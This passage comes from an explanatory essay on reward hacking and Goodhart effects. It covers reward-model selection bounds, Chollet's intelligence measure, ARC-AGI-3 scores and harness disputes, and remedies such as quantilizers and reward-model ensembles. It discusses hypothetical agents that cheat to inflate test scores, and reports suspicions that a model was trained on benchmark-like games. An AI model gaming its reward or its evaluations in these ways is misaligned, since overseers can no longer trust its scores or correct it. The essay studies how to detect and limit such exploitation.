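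The part with *K* limits how selective the system can be. Picking the best of *N* answers corresponds to *K* = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The formula then allows a gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations, and a perfect judge would get about 3.2. The part with *M* limits what the system can learn from its data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and contain no information about the rest, so the system can at best choose the best answer it has data on. Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow in line with log(*pM*), because a smaller *K* misses possible gains and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

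To test the effect of *M*, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers to new questions. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish between the two curves. For the larger reward models, √log *M* fitted significantly better. The pattern also held roughly when noise reversed a third of the labelled comparisons.

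More data brings sharply diminishing returns under this rule. If the gain were proportional to √log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise it by only about 40%.

These experiments define the gold model's output as the truth, so they measure only inaccuracy and can't detect where that output differs from what people value. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing answers. They leave both tests with human preferences and further training of the language model to future work.

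### When optimising a proxy stays safe

The proof by Aouad and colleagues contains a case in which optimising a proxy is safe. The proxy is the average true reward of an answer, given all the evidence:

*proxy*(*i*) = E[ *true reward of i* | *evidence* ].

For any policy based on that evidence, the expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other.

The trainer choosing among agents can do this with the formula for the average true value. Suppose one agent scores 90 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, and another scores 75 on a test with a standard deviation of 5. The formula gives 58 for the first agent and 70 for the second, so the trainer should choose the second, even though its test score is lower.

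This works only if the trainer's probabilities are right. A trainer who knows about the cheating agents will take a score of 200 as a sign of the trick and value it at about zero, but one who has never thought of the trick will value it at 50 + 150/2 = 125 points and choose the cheating agent.

A trainer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a proxy should count as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward before optimisation and optimising it then yields less true reward than some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a system optimising its repaired proxy will do at least as well as the reference policy, but the system could still fall far short of what a better proxy would achieve.

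### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that comes close to a score for learning. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form,

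*intelligence* = average over tasks of [ *skill* · *difficulty* / (*prior knowledge* + *experience*) ].

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond the examples the system has practised on:

*difficulty* = K(*solution* | *training solution*) / K(*solution*).

The training solution is the shortest program that does best on the practice examples, and the task solution is the shortest program that does well enough at the whole task. If the task solution is 1,000 bits long and still takes 600 bits to describe given the training solution, the difficulty is 0.6. If it takes only 10 bits, the difficulty is 0.01, because the task is nearly a repeat of the practice. Difficulty, prior knowledge and experience are all measured using Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can calculate the score in general.

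Chollet's substitute is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, now run by ARC Prize, which he co-founded. Solving them takes no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is. This keeps prior knowledge roughly equal, and practice should help little because the puzzles are new, so skill alone can stand in for the whole formula.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original version, and that each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% by July 2026.

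### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the latest version, which consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve all the games. The score depends on both success and the number of actions. According to The Decoder, it squares a player's efficiency relative to people, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

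A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember. These are the main results from March to September 2026:

| Model | Reported | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March | Standard | below 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
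| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 July | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the 7.8% score both scandalously bad and scandalously good, because people easily beat it but GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% three months earlier.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model in different setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two similar settings, with which GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3%. The tripling in the title must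 start from a higher figure than ARC Prize's official 7.8%, because 38.3% is nearly five times that.

A low score had therefore partly measured forgetting, so the test understated ability, an error that benchmark critics usually worry about less than overstatement. But the right amount of memory isn't obvious. Chollet's formula applies to a whole system, so someone has to decide whether the software around a model is part of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports them along with the cost.

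His rule makes sense because a special harness can contain the knowledge a system is supposed to acquire. The Decoder reported in March that a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Comparing results across harnesses is also misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used about half as many tokens on games it solved with both harnesses.

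The test would still be misspecified even if everyone agreed on a harness, because Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, while the test counts only actions taken during the games. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar games, although under the formula that extra experience should count against it. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden, which prevents a model from memorising them but not from practising on others like them.

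There is some evidence that this matters. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular kind, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true.

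OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize confirms that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". A model could score 99.9% without meeting this definition, because a set of short games covers few of the skills people can learn. The designers also chose the games' goals, so the score is not evidence that a system can tell which skills are worth having.

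### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to optimise less. A trainer can stop early, limit how far a system moves from its original behaviour, or use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent instead of taking the top candidate. Suppose the trainer picks at random from the top 1% of a very large pool of agents in which one in 1,000 cheats. Cheats will make up a tenth of that group, and the chosen agent will be worth about 62 points on average. If the trainer always took the top scorer instead, the chosen agent would be worth almost nothing.

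It is hard to know how much to optimise. A trainer who picked from the top 0.1% would get only cheats. Aouad and colleagues offer a usable rule, but it accounts for errors from limited data and can't detect a trick that the gold model itself would reward. Maier and colleagues may therefore still be right that nobody can locate the point at which a misspecified proxy breaks down. Limiting optimisation is also hard to reconcile with an instruction to learn as much as possible, because it means passing over some excellent candidates along with the cheats.

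A trainer who understands the likely errors loses less by treating the objective as uncertain. One method trains several reward models and treats their scores as less reliable when they disagree. Another ranks answers by a cautious estimate of their reward instead of the best guess. Zhu and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, showed that a policy trained on the best guess can fail where a cautious one succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant cases. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Language models that judge which tasks are interesting could have the same problem, since they learned from much of the same text.

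A trainer can also replace the proxy as it becomes less reliable. ARC Prize does this openly, saying that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Replacement can correct errors that nobody foresaw, because each new test draws on what people learned from the old one's failures. But people have to recognise when a high score no longer means what it used to, and they have to keep up with leading models, which went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to 62.7% or more in about six months.

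Waiting until a proxy stops being a good measure is reasonable for a benchmark, because a misleadingly high score on puzzle games does little direct harm. Waiting is riskier when the proxy is the objective of an agent that acts in the world, since the trainer may discover the error only after the agent has exploited it. Such an agent needs a limit on optimisation while people are still finding out what its score leaves out.
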